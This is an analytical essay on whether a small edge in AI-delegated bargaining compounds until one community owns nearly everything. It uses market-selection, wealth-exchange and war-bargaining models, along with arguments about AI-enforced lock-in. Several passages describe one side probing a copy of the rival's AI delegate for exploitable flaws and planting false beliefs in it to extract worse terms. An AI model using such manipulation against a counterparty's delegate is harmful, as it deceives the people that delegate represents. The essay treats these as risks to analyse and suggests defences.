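A simpler estimate multiplies the number of stars by the output of the Sun. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, a range that includes the 2 × 10^21 in *A Map of the Universe*. Even 10^21 stars as bright as the Sun would give about 115 doublings, after which A would have 99.8%. The number of doublings is probably a little high, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but correcting it would hardly change A's share.

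Large errors in the inputs also change the number of doublings very little. If humanity used twice as much energy as Ord says, there would be one fewer. He calculates that spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, which removes ten doublings. Dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy, compared with less than 0.1% for stars, so a civilisation that could do this might gain about six doublings. All of this assumes the standard model of dark energy, the unknown form of energy that is making the universe expand faster. Under some other models, which astronomers cannot yet rule out, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies within reach.

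According to the table, A would have 92% before anyone needed energy from another star. Under this rule, most of the shift would happen inside the solar system, and the split would be mostly settled by the time the communities divided up other galaxies.

The later doublings would also come slowly. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the galaxies within range would take 30 billion years. After about 150 billion years, separate groups of galaxies could no longer affect each other, so communities in different groups could not bargain.

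Some later growth might not involve bargaining either. Ord notes that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and that the universe will be about a trillion times colder in 500 billion years. A civilisation that waited could in theory do a trillion times as much computation with the same energy, which is another 40 doublings. Both communities would get the same benefit by waiting, so A's bargaining advantage would not increase its share.

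### How much of the growth comes from bargains

So far the proportional split has assumed that all growth is surplus from agreements. Much of it might not be. A community that builds solar collectors around stars it already owns grows without negotiating with anyone. Suppose that only a fraction f of all growth is bargained surplus, and that the rest comes to each community in proportion to its holdings. The odds then rise more slowly, and while the edge is small this approximation holds:

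ln(odds) ≈ 4 × edge × f × ln(final total / initial total)

With a 52/48 split the edge is 0.02, and 115 doublings make the last logarithm about 80.

| Fraction of growth that is bargained surplus | A's share after 115 doublings |
|---|---|
| All | 99.8% |
| Half | 96% |
| A fifth | 78% |
| A tenth | 65% |
| A hundredth | 52% |

The difference between 99.8% and 65% matters mainly if B has linear values, because even 0.2% of the reachable stars equals about 20 million Milky Ways.

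The formula depends on the product of the edge and the fraction, so halving either has the same effect. If all growth were bargained surplus, even a split of 50.5/49.5 would give A about 83% after 115 doublings. GPT-5's expected share against the weakest of the 13 models in the *PieArena* ranking was much larger, at 64%, and a community with that advantage would need about six doublings to reach 90%.

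The fraction is hard to estimate. Two communities with linear values and secure holdings have little to offer each other, which suggests that the fraction is small. If settling new galaxies without an agreement would mean war, it might be close to 1. But such an agreement might also give each side a veto, and then the fixed split would describe the situation better.

### Markets in which the better forecaster ends with everything

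Economists have studied for decades whether traders with more accurate beliefs take all the wealth from the others, which is a similar problem. The idea that they do is called the market selection hypothesis. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example that can be explained with a coin.

In each round, traders can buy one asset that pays out if a fair coin lands heads and another that pays out if it lands tails. All of them save the same fraction of their wealth and get logarithmic value from consumption, so each trader's best plan is to put a fraction of her savings into heads equal to the probability she assigns to heads. An accurate trader therefore puts half on each side, while one who mistakenly thinks heads has a 60% chance puts 60% on heads.

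Each heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.5/0.6, and each tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. One of each raises the ratio by a factor of 25/24, so its natural logarithm rises by about 0.02 per round on average. In a typical run, the accurate trader has 90% of their combined wealth after about 108 rounds.

A smaller mistake does much less damage. If the other trader thinks heads has a 52% chance, the logarithm of the ratio rises by only 0.0008 per round, a hundred times more slowly than when the odds multiply by 52/48 each round. Reaching 90% would take about 2,700 rounds, and even then luck would have moved the ratio about as much as accuracy had. The damage grows roughly with the square of the error, because a trader who is slightly wrong still makes nearly the right bets. A two-point edge in beliefs is therefore much less dangerous than a two-point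 edge in surplus share.

The formal results hold only under certain conditions. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarises Blume and Easley's 1992 finding that if all traders have the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth. But if no trader maximises this way, the winners need not be those with the most accurate predictions. Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save, and showed that among equally patient traders, the accurate ones drive out the rest.

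Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Only beliefs and patience determine who survives, regardless of attitude to risk. Their later survey combines the two in a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor (how much next period's consumption counts compared with this period's) minus a measure of how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Traders whose index is below the highest one lose everything in the long run.

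Patience can therefore outweigh accuracy. Suppose the accurate trader in the coin example has a discount factor of 0.95, and the trader who thinks heads has a 60% chance has one of 0.98. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.041, so the mistaken trader ends up with everything. Similarly, a community with a slightly worse delegate might come out ahead if it saved more of what it won.

The result also requires complete markets, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event. In one of Blume and Easley's counterexamples, there is only one asset. One buyer correctly expects it to double her money, while another wrongly expects it to triple his. The optimist saves more because he expects to earn more, so the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from a half at date 1 to about 2.5% at date 10. She cannot profit from his mistake because no contract lets her bet against him.

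The result can also fail if the economy's total resources grow without limit. The traders' payoff functions then also affect who survives, and a less accurate trader can win. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that the hypothesis holds if total resources or relative risk aversion has an upper limit, but does not hold much more generally. The reachable universe is finite on the standard cosmological model, so total resources do have a limit, though they could double 115 times before reaching it.

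In these models, an advantage that shrinks over time can still produce a lopsided outcome. Suppose two traders both learn the truth from experience, but one learns more slowly because she has an extra unknown quantity to estimate. Blume and Easley find that her share of the wealth still falls toward zero. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of her rival's wealth to hers grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold increase in that ratio would take about a hundred times as many rounds.

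In these markets, as in the proportional split, the logarithm of the odds rises at a steady average rate. But the total doesn't have to grow, because traders win wealth from each other, as happens with rebargained holdings. The losing trader signs every contract willingly because she believes it is better than not trading. If she had never traded, she could have kept consuming her own income, which is always above zero in the model.

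To take what B already owns, A's delegate would only need to give B's delegate slightly wrong beliefs and then offer it bets. This is more plausible than B's delegate knowingly accepting bad terms. B could protect its existing holdings by refusing to bet them. Traders in these models have that option but never see a reason to use it.

Ordinary rationality would not be enough to protect B. In *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), the traders who survive are those whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. Some rational investment rules do not maximise that rate, so traders who follow them can lose all their wealth to others whose behaviour no rational preferences could explain.

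### Fair bets that still leave one owner

One party can also end up with everything when nobody has an edge. In *Distributions of money in model markets of economy* (2002), Chakraborti simulated 1,000 traders who started with 1,000 units of money between them. At each step, two random traders each staked as much as the poorer of the two owned and divided the pot at random. After 15 million trades, more than 99% of the traders had nothing. This became known as the yard-sale model. In the version that later researchers usually study, the stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer party's wealth, and a fair coin decides who wins it.

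Suppose A has 90 units, B has 10, and the stake in each round is a tenth of what B has at the time. If B wins and then loses, it goes from 10 to 11 to 9.9. If it loses and then wins, it goes from 10 to 9 to 9.9. Either way, B loses 1% of its holdings to A. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) explains that the richer party can withstand a longer run of losses because the stake is a smaller fraction of its wealth.

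*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) proves that one party ends up with everything with probability 1, although nobody's expected wealth ever changes. With two communities, each one's chance of winning everything therefore equals its starting share. If A and B begin with half each, B has a 50% chance of owning the universe and a 50% chance of owning nothing. Only a community with linear values would find that as good as keeping its half. Being more cautious doesn't change an agent's chance of winning everything.

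Rebargained holdings is the closest of the four illustrations, with luck in place of an advantage. The total is fixed and the parties risk what they already own. But no bet is worse on average than refusing it, so a delegate that compared only average holdings would have no reason to decline.

If A also has a small edge, the outcome depends on the size of the stakes. Suppose A wins each bet with a probability of 52% and the stake is a fraction s of the poorer party's holdings. When A is the poorer party, the logarithm of its holdings changes on average by about 0.04s − s²/2 per bet. The first term comes from the edge. The second is negative because a win and a loss of the same percentage leave A with less than it started with. The average change is positive only if s is less than 8%.

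With stakes below that level, A recovers from any run of bad luck and ends with nearly everything, but with larger stakes, whichever community falls behind tends to stay behind, even if it is A. If both start with equal holdings, A has roughly a 90% chance of winning everything when each stake is a tenth of the poorer party's holdings, and roughly a 70% chance when it is a fifth. A slightly better delegate therefore helps most over many small bets, while a few very large ones leave more to chance.

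Whether a small advantage grows also depends on how the stakes are set. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) reviews models in which the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth instead of a fraction of the poorer party's. Wealth in these models settles into a stable distribution, because rich agents have much more to lose in each exchange. According to the review, no rich agent who wanted a profit would accept such a bet with a poor one, because the expected loss would far exceed the expected gain. Limiting the risk in each transaction also made the distribution of wealth considerably more equal in the simulations in *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (Giordano, Cortés and colleagues, 2025).

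### An advantage for the rich against a common pool

Chakraborti mentions taxes as a way to stop one trader from ending up with everything. Boghosian and colleagues work out how much redistribution that would take. In their version of the yard-sale model, every agent pays a small fraction of its wealth into a pool, which is then divided equally among all agents. The richer party in each bet also has a better chance of winning, and this advantage grows with the wealth gap.

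Let τ be the strength of the redistribution and ζ the strength of the advantage. If ζ is smaller than τ, no single agent holds a noticeable fraction of the total wealth. If ζ is larger, one agent ends up with a fraction 1 − τ/ζ of the total and the others share the rest. That agent gets half if the advantage is twice as strong as the redistribution, and 90% if it is ten times as strong. In an earlier model by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party had the same advantage however large the wealth gap was, and one agent took everything once the advantage passed a critical level.

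These results describe economies with very many agents, small transactions and no production, so the exact threshold does not carry over to A and B. A's edge also comes from its delegate, not its wealth. But a similar calculation works for the proportional split. At each doubling, the edge raises A's share by about 0.055 × a × (1 − a), where a is that share. If the communities also pool a fraction r of everything they own at each doubling and divide it equally, A's share falls by r × (a − 0.5). A's share stops changing when the two effects are equal.

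If r is 5%, A's share settles at about 72%, and if r is 1%, it settles at about 92%. Without a pool, A's share would keep rising towards 100%. The pool limits A's share only if A keeps contributing after becoming the richer community, even though it would then put in more than it got back every time.

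## Does winning one bargain make the next easier to win?

The calculations so far kept A's edge at two percentage points however rich A became. If a richer community also gets better terms, the outcome depends on how much the terms improve with wealth.

### A model with one new number

Let s be A's share of the surplus in each bargain, and let c measure how strongly that share follows holdings. A simple way to connect them is

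ln(s / (1 − s)) = 0.08 + c × ln(odds of holdings)

The left side is the logit of s, as in the rule that ranked the models in *PieArena*. When the two communities own equal amounts, the last term is zero and the remaining 0.08 gives a 52/48 split. If A owns twice as much as B, it wins 52% when c is 0, 68% when c is 1, and 75% when c is 1.5.

This model shows where the danger begins, but it is only an illustration. No experiment described so far measures c, and a single constant may not describe real bargaining well.

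Suppose both communities reinvest everything they win and all growth is bargained surplus. A's share of holdings stops changing once A wins the same fraction of each new surplus as it already owns. At that point both logarithms in the formula are the same number, L. So L = 0.08 + cL, and therefore

L = 0.08 / (1 − c)

| c | A's final share | Doublings needed to cover half the remaining distance |
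|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 83% | 20 |
| 1 | no resting point | – |

The last column measures distance on the logarithmic scale. At c = 0 the model is the fixed split of the previous section, and at c = 1 it is the proportional split, in which A reaches 90% after about 40 doublings. As c rises from 0, A's final share changes little until c is close to 1. At c = 0.5, B loses only two points more than it would if wealth had no effect.

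If only a tenth of growth is bargained surplus and the rest is divided in proportion to holdings, A's share approaches the same limit but takes ten times as long. At c = 0.95, A's share would be about 63% after 115 doublings.

When c is above 1, the starting shares decide the outcome. From an equal start, A would reach 90% of holdings after about 20 doublings if c were 1.1 and after about nine if c were 1.5. But if A began with less than 46% at c = 1.5, its share would shrink despite its better delegate, and B would end up with nearly everything.

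### Concessions that weaken the side that makes them

The best-studied reason for c to be large is that the parties bargain over the things that make them strong. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each period, state 1 demands a division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and eliminates one. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so a state that gives up land in one period is weaker in the next.

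Fearon proves that state 2 never fights to avoid a long decline, provided that the states are not attracted to risk, they can divide the land as finely as they like, and small changes in territory cause only small changes in strength. State 1 always asks for just enough to leave state 2 indifferent between fighting now and accepting.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose also that a war would do state 2 as much harm as losing one year's benefit from all the land, and that next year's benefits count for 90% as much as this year's. State 1 can then take one percentage point of the territory a year. If they start with half each, state 2 disappears after 50 years, without a war being fought. If next year's benefits count for 99% as much, state 1 can take only a hundredth of a point a year, and state 2 disappears after 5,000 years.

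If the land had no effect on strength, state 2 in the 90% case would give up ten points at once and nothing afterwards. Because the land does affect strength, state 2 concedes much less each year, but the demands never stop.

The outcome changes when strength depends less, or more, on territory. Let the slope be the number of percentage points that a state's chance of winning rises for each extra point of territory, starting from equality. If the slope is below 1, territory settles at a stable division, and state 1's fraction is

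1/2 + (cost of war × impatience) / (1 − slope)

Here impatience is one minus the weight on next year's benefits. State 1 gets more than half because it makes all the offers. With the same cost of war and a 99% weight on next year's benefits, it ends with 52% if the slope is 0.5 and 60% if the slope is 0.9. Dividing by 1 − slope magnifies state 1's advantage, just as dividing by 1 − c magnifies A's edge.

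If the slope is above 1, the state with the early lead eliminates or nearly eliminates the other. At a slope of 1.5, state 1 loses if it starts with less than 48%. It then has to hand over territory year after year to prevent an attack, even though it makes every offer.

One of Fearon's formulas for the chance of winning a war has the same form as the model above. The logit of that chance rises in proportion to the log odds of territory. But the formula doesn't describe how two delegates divide a surplus, so it doesn't give a value for c.

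Fearon extends the main results from the case where state 1 makes all the offers to any procedure in which both states can fight instead of accepting an offer, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction. When the slope is above 1, both states may also prefer a range of roughly equal divisions to war. Whether these divisions last depends on the bargaining procedure.

### When the weaker side fights

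A state can decline peacefully only if it can concede in small steps. In another of Fearon's examples, a river runs halfway between two capitals, and a state that controls land on both banks is sure to win a war. A state may prefer fighting to giving up any of its bank, because the other state cannot commit to leaving its new advantage unused.

In this model, even a small jump in strength can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this to the assumption that war's costs fall within a single period, which makes them negligible compared with a long future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d) to cause a war. When d is 20%, a concession would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points before fighting made sense.

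Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, gives a more general rule. Bargaining breaks down when one side's walk-away value is about to rise by more than the whole surplus. In the earlier example, A and B could each secure 40 units alone and share 100 by agreement. Suppose that A will soon be able to secure 65. B can then expect at most 35 from later bargains, so it does better to walk away now with 40. A could prevent this by giving B at least five units in advance, if it has them, or by agreeing to limit its growth in strength.

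Powell admits that the required shift is suspiciously large and calls for more work on what would cause it. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to change. Powell thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, because a few seats can shift power suddenly only where rules give the majority special privileges.

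The size of the gains from winning also matters. *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (Powell 2013) models a government facing an armed opposition that it can weaken over time. If ending the opposition would bring few new economic benefits, the government buys it off and eliminates it as quickly as it peacefully can. If the benefits would be large, the government tries to win by force. Settling other star systems might bring very large benefits of this kind if nobody could begin until one community was in control.

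Peace is even harder to keep when the parties cannot pay each other. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models this case with rulers who divide the benefits of office according to their power. When two rulers fight, each one's chance of winning depends on their relative power raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 2, a ruler with 60% of the power wins with a probability of 69% and so gains by attacking. If it is 0.5, the weaker ruler, with 40% of the power, wins with a probability of 45% and so gains by attacking. Power-sharing between two rulers is stable only if the exponent is exactly 1. But fights in this model destroy nothing, which removes the main reason to keep the peace.

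All these results assume that the parties cannot make binding promises about the future. If AI delegates can sign unbreakable contracts, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, B could give up a star on the condition that A never use it to demand more, and B would then lose only that star.

### From a stronger fallback to better terms

Combining these models gives a rough estimate of c. Suppose A and B want to divide a region that nobody owns. If they don't agree, they will fight for it and destroy a fraction v of its value. A's odds of winning are the ratio of A's holdings to B's, raised to the power k, where k measures how decisive an advantage in resources is.

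If they agree, each gets its walk-away value plus half of what they save by not fighting. With p as A's chance of winning, A's share of the region is

(1 − v) × p + v / 2

Starting from equality, a small rise in the logarithm of A's odds raises the logit of p by k times as much, and the logit of A's share by k × (1 − v) times as much. For the region as a whole, this has the same effect as a c of about

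k × (1 − v)

If k is 1 and fighting destroys a fifth of the region, c is about 0.8, and the communities return to equal holdings. If k is 1.5 instead, c is about 1.2, and a small lead grows until the leader has about 84%. It stops there because the weaker community still gets half of the value that peace saves. If fighting would destroy half of the region, c is 0.75 even with k at 1.5, and the communities again return to equal holdings.

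In the second case, A and B can have identical delegates and still end up with 84% and 16%. A's two-point edge would matter mainly because it would determine who got ahead first. More destructive weapons would help the weaker side, as long as both sides are rational enough to avoid using them.

### When the last agreement is the next default

A community can turn past wins into future ones without an army, because in many institutions an agreement stays in force until the parties replace it. The last division is then what everyone gets if the next talks fail. If every community must consent to a change, B can protect what it has by refusing. Fearon similarly conjectures that if two states must both agree to any change in territory, a division that neither would fight to overturn should last.

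Majority voting can have the opposite effect. Suppose A, B and a third community, D, hold 34, 33 and 33 units, and any change to the division needs two votes, including A's. A could propose taking everything from D, giving one unit to B and keeping the rest. B gains from this, so it votes in favor, and the division becomes 66, 34 and 0. In the next round, D has nothing, so A can win its vote by offering it one unit and take everything from B. A now has 99 units, and it can repeat the process, giving away less each time.

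This example assumes that communities vote for whatever gives them more in the current round. A more farsighted B would see that if it helps impoverish D, D will accept less for its vote later, so B would refuse or demand much more than one unit. Still, A gains without a better delegate or greater wealth. B would be safer if its holdings could not be reduced without its consent.

### Growth that speeds up with size

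Advanced AI could make an early economic lead much more valuable. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output, so growth could speed up as an economy gets larger.

In the essay's simplest case, countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its size. If A starts with 52 units and B with 48, A has 90% of the total once the total has grown 55-fold (less than six doublings), and 99% after a little over nine doublings. This case involves no bargaining, but it has the same effect on holdings as c = 2 with no edge.

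Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow together. A country can then pull ahead of everyone else only if it starts with more than half of the world economy, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

A country in that position might benefit just from threatening to cut off trade. Stopping trade could perhaps reduce everyone's output to a third for a while, but a country with more than half of the total would still come out ahead in the long run. It could therefore use the threat to insist on deals that let it keep pulling ahead. Faster growth thus improves a country's walk-away value, and B would get worse terms even if its delegate were as good as A's.

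Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. It tentatively concludes that the leader could still do so, but only with a concerted effort to stop that spread. A community that shares values but has members in many countries might find such an effort even harder to organise.

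Unclaimed resources could matter more than growth on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system, which would correspond to a c of more than 5. If it could seize only 60%, its lead would stay the same.

Automation also removes income from work, which now limits inequality. Suppose A and B each earn 50 units a year from work and a 5% return on capital, with 200 units of capital for A and 100 for B. A's total income is 60 and B's is 55, so A gets 52% of new income although it owns 67% of the capital. If machines do all the work, so that all income comes from capital at the same 5% return, A gets 67%. A's share of the capital then stops shrinking, but it grows only if A saves a larger fraction of its income than B or earns a higher return.

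### How much bargaining skill can money buy?

A richer community could also buy more computing power for its delegate. Suppose each community spends the same fraction of its holdings on its delegate, and each doubling of that spending raises the delegate's skill on the *PieArena* scale by a fixed amount. Then c is that amount divided by ln 2 (about 0.69).

Every doubling of spending would have to raise skill by 0.69 for c to reach 1 by this route alone. The gap between the first and last of the 13 ranked models was only 0.58. In Liang and Xu's experiments, switching the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 changed the logit of the buyer's share by about 0.12. If a doubling of spending added 0.07 to skill, c would be 0.1 and A's final share would rise only from 52% to about 52.2%.

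Returns to spending on delegates should also diminish, because there are only so many mistakes to avoid in a negotiation. Both communities will probably be able to afford nearly perfect delegates long before either controls a galaxy, and further spending would then make little difference.

Spending on manipulation might work differently. If A can afford ten times as many trial attacks on a copy of B's delegate, it may find a flaw that lets it learn B's walk-away value in every later bargain. That one discovery could cause a large jump in A's share, which would not appear in a model where wealth has a smooth effect. How long the gain lasts depends on how quickly B notices and repairs the flaw.

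The weaker side may also stop trying to keep up. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society in which people build up power to win contests over resources. Power is harder to gain the faster someone builds it up, and it wears away without upkeep. The chance of winning depends on the difference between one person's power and another's.

A small increase in power is worth nearly three times as much in a contest between equals as when one side has a 90% chance of winning. Close rivals therefore keep investing and stay level, while someone far behind gains too little to justify the effort. Papazyan proves that equality becomes unstable once a society has enough members, and that only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies remain stable. But the model's players care only about their own generation, and Papazyan notes that the results change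 if they are patient enough, as communities that plan for billions of years might be.

### Why wealth may not improve the terms much

Greater wealth can make a community less afraid of losing a deal. Suppose A securely owns 90 units and B securely owns 10, and each values its total holdings logarithmically. If they bargain over a surplus of 100, the equal-weight Nash solution gives A about 61% of it. In this case wealth has the same effect as a c of about 0.2. The split is close to equal if the surplus is small compared with what each already owns, and equal if both communities value their holdings linearly.

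A larger share can even weaken a bargainer. In Rasmusen's model, toughness raises the risk that talks collapse, and the party with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it would lose more from a collapse. If A expected most of the surplus, it would have more to lose than B by holding out for the rest, which would keep c low.

B's consent may also be worth the same however little B owns, as in the fixed split. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's author suggests, for example, that a company with the most advanced AI would still want help from ASML, which has a strong monopoly on essential chip-making machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with a competitor.

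Another participant replies that the AI company could steal ASML's data, buy the firm or pay its suppliers to switch sides. A small community with something essential to offer would face the same risk. It could get good terms as long as paying it cost A less than developing a substitute, but A's growing wealth would make a substitute easier to afford.

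## Can one founding agreement fix unequal shares for good?

A small bargaining advantage compounds only over many bargains. A *founding agreement* is a single early bargain that sets long-lasting shares, or the rules for setting later ones, and it can make two communities very unequal in one step.

A founding agreement can also protect B. Under the proportional split, a 52/48 edge gives A 99.8% of everything after 115 doublings. If the communities instead agreed at the start that A would get 52% of all new resources whatever each side contributed, A would end with about 52%.

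Whether A would sign depends on what both sides know at the time. If they know that A has the better delegate and that the proportional split will follow if talks fail, A can expect 99.8% by refusing, and it would accept nothing less if it values resources linearly. But if neither knows whose delegate will turn out better, each has an even chance of getting 99.8% or 0.2%. A community that values resources logarithmically would consider that gamble only as good as a guaranteed 4.5%, so two such communities would gladly settle for half each.

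### What two rivals would accept

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, by Fin Moorhouse, describes two great powers, A and B, that face a similar choice. Moorhouse has the United States and China in mind. Each power now holds 10 units of resources, and without a deal one will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1.

Moorhouse assumes that both powers agree on the odds and that value is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. Without a deal, a power that wins with probability p has an expected value of 4p, which is as good as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. At even odds this comes to 100 units for each side, or 1% of the total.

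| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A prefers 5,000 guaranteed units to the gamble as long as 4p is below the logarithm of 5,000 (about 3.7), which means A's chance of winning is below about 92%. The same is true for B, so both accept an even split whenever A's chance is between about 8% and 92%.

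These results depend heavily on logarithmic values, since two powers with linear values would have no surplus to share. If only A's values were linear, A would demand about 5,000 units at even odds and B would still accept 100. Dividing the surplus equally would then give A about 7,450 units and B about 2,550, even with identical delegates.

Moorhouse also describes early deals between individuals that lead to unequal shares without anyone having an advantage. Annie and Bob each expect 100 units if resources in space become available and 10 if they don't, with even odds. Bob is more averse to risk, so he promises Annie 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. Both prefer this to no deal, but in the rich future Annie has 65% of their combined units.

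In a more extreme example, a moral theory has a 10% chance of being correct. Ava believes resources would do 100 times more good if it is, while Ben values them equally either way. Both start with 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all of his units if the theory proves correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben gains slightly on average, but he has a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. A very unequal outcome is therefore weak evidence that anyone manipulated a delegate.

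### A large mistake costs more than a small edge

At even odds, the powers in Moorhouse's example could agree on any division that gives each side between 1% and 99%. If A wins 52% of the surplus, it gets 5,196 units and B gets 4,804, about 4% less than an equal share. But if A can push B's delegate down to its walk-away value, B gets 100 units, 98% less than an equal share.

A could do even more damage by changing what the delegate believes about B's walk-away value. If A persuades the delegate that B has only a 20% chance of winning, the delegate will think that 10^0.8 units, or about 6, is as good as no deal. But B's real chance is 50%, which makes refusing worth 100 units, so signing for 6 would leave B much worse off than refusing.

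The false belief would hurt B even if its delegate bargained well. Suppose A's delegate acts as though the odds were 80/20. The equal-weight Nash solution for those odds gives B about 2,150 units, less than half of what it would get at the true odds.

B would find such a claim hard to check. B's chance of winning could depend on A's secret weapons research or on technologies that nobody has built yet. A might reveal real strengths, which would be honest bargaining, but also claim false ones.

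Several smaller bargains would be safer for B than one large one. If A's two-point edge came from attacks that win the whole surplus 4% of the time, and the communities divided the 10,000 units in ten separate bargains, B would have about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing all ten. This works only if the failures are independent. If A has found a flaw in the delegate that it can exploit every time, splitting the surplus into ten bargains would not make B any safer.

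B could also choose a minimum before the talks began and give its delegate no power to lower it. If the minimum were 4,500 units, A could talk B out of no more than a tenth of an equal share. But the talks would fail whenever A insisted on more than 5,500, even if A had good reasons to.

### How an agreement could outlast its makers

A bad agreement matters less if it soon collapses. No higher authority enforces treaties between great powers, and a power that becomes confident it can take everything has a strong reason to break them. Advanced AI might change this.

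In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a human would make it possible to create institutions that pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Today, laws and treaties become harder to apply as circumstances change, because their authors die and leave only a text. An AI system could discuss an agreement in great detail with its signatories, and later generations could ask the system how the agreement applies to unforeseen cases.

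Keeping the system unchanged is partly an engineering problem. An institution could store copies in many places and correct random errors by comparing them. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a digit wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The institution could catch slower changes in goals by restarting an original copy and asking it to judge what later versions were doing. These methods would preserve a clause that B's delegate had misunderstood just as well as one that both sides wanted.

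MacAskill extends the idea to treaties in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries could build a treaty's terms into all their military and police AI systems, provided each could check the other's systems. MacAskill also argues that the arrangement need not be permanent at first. A government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

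About 27 steps of this kind would cover a billion years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the whole series would have only about a 25% chance. For the series to be likely to succeed, each step would have to make the next one more reliable.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals than that copies would survive. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. Ending old age among human rulers might add little stability. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which it would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

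A bigger problem for A and B is that the most detailed version of this argument assumes one institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Two rivals would need another way to hold each other to the terms. Moorhouse suggests that they could grow at matching rates and punish small violations before either side could win outright. This works only if each can see what the other is building, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly used satellites and inspections to verify limits on nuclear weapons.

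The rivals could also build AI systems that retaliate automatically, or that damage their own side if it cheats. Or they could jointly design an AI force strong enough to stop either of them. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. One side might develop a decisive technology in secret, and it might be hard to verify what the other side's enforcement system would really do.

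An unreliable agreement could still be worth signing. Suppose an even split has a 50% chance of holding, and otherwise the powers return to their original gamble. With logarithmic value, that prospect is as good as a guaranteed 707 units, seven times as much as having no deal. The agreement would be worth less if B had to disarm first.

Distance would make enforcement harder. If a community in the Andromeda galaxy broke an agreement, people in the Milky Way would not hear about it for more than two million years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a basic code, including property rights, wherever it settles. Settlers could also ask this AI to enforce their contracts with people in other star systems.

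The proposal has serious drawbacks. A badly chosen code might last forever, and if all the enforcers shared a bug, they could fail everywhere. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task. A community with a better delegate would also have good reason to shape the code, because slightly changing what counts as a violation could be worth more than two extra points of surplus.

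### First claims on distant stars

Nobody would need to enforce an agreement over distant stars if their owners could easily defend them. MacAskill thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever got them first could keep them indefinitely. The first claims could also come early, because sending small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

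The rule for first claims could therefore matter much more than A's edge. Suppose A has 52% of all wealth. If the stars are auctioned and both communities spend the same fraction of their wealth, A gets about 52% of the stars. If each star belongs to whoever reaches it first, nearly all of them could go to one side. Both communities start from the same place, so with equally fast probes, a lead of one day would be enough to reach every star first.

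Slightly faster probes could reverse the result. If A launches a year before B at 99% of the speed of light, and B's probes travel at 99.9%, B overtakes A after about 110 light-years and reaches almost every other star first. Both communities would then have reason to spend enormous amounts of energy on tiny gains in speed. Forethought warns that such a race might waste much of the universe's resources, though nobody knows how much energy could usefully be spent on speed. Dividing the sky in advance would avoid the waste, so the communities would have a surplus to share even if their values were linear.

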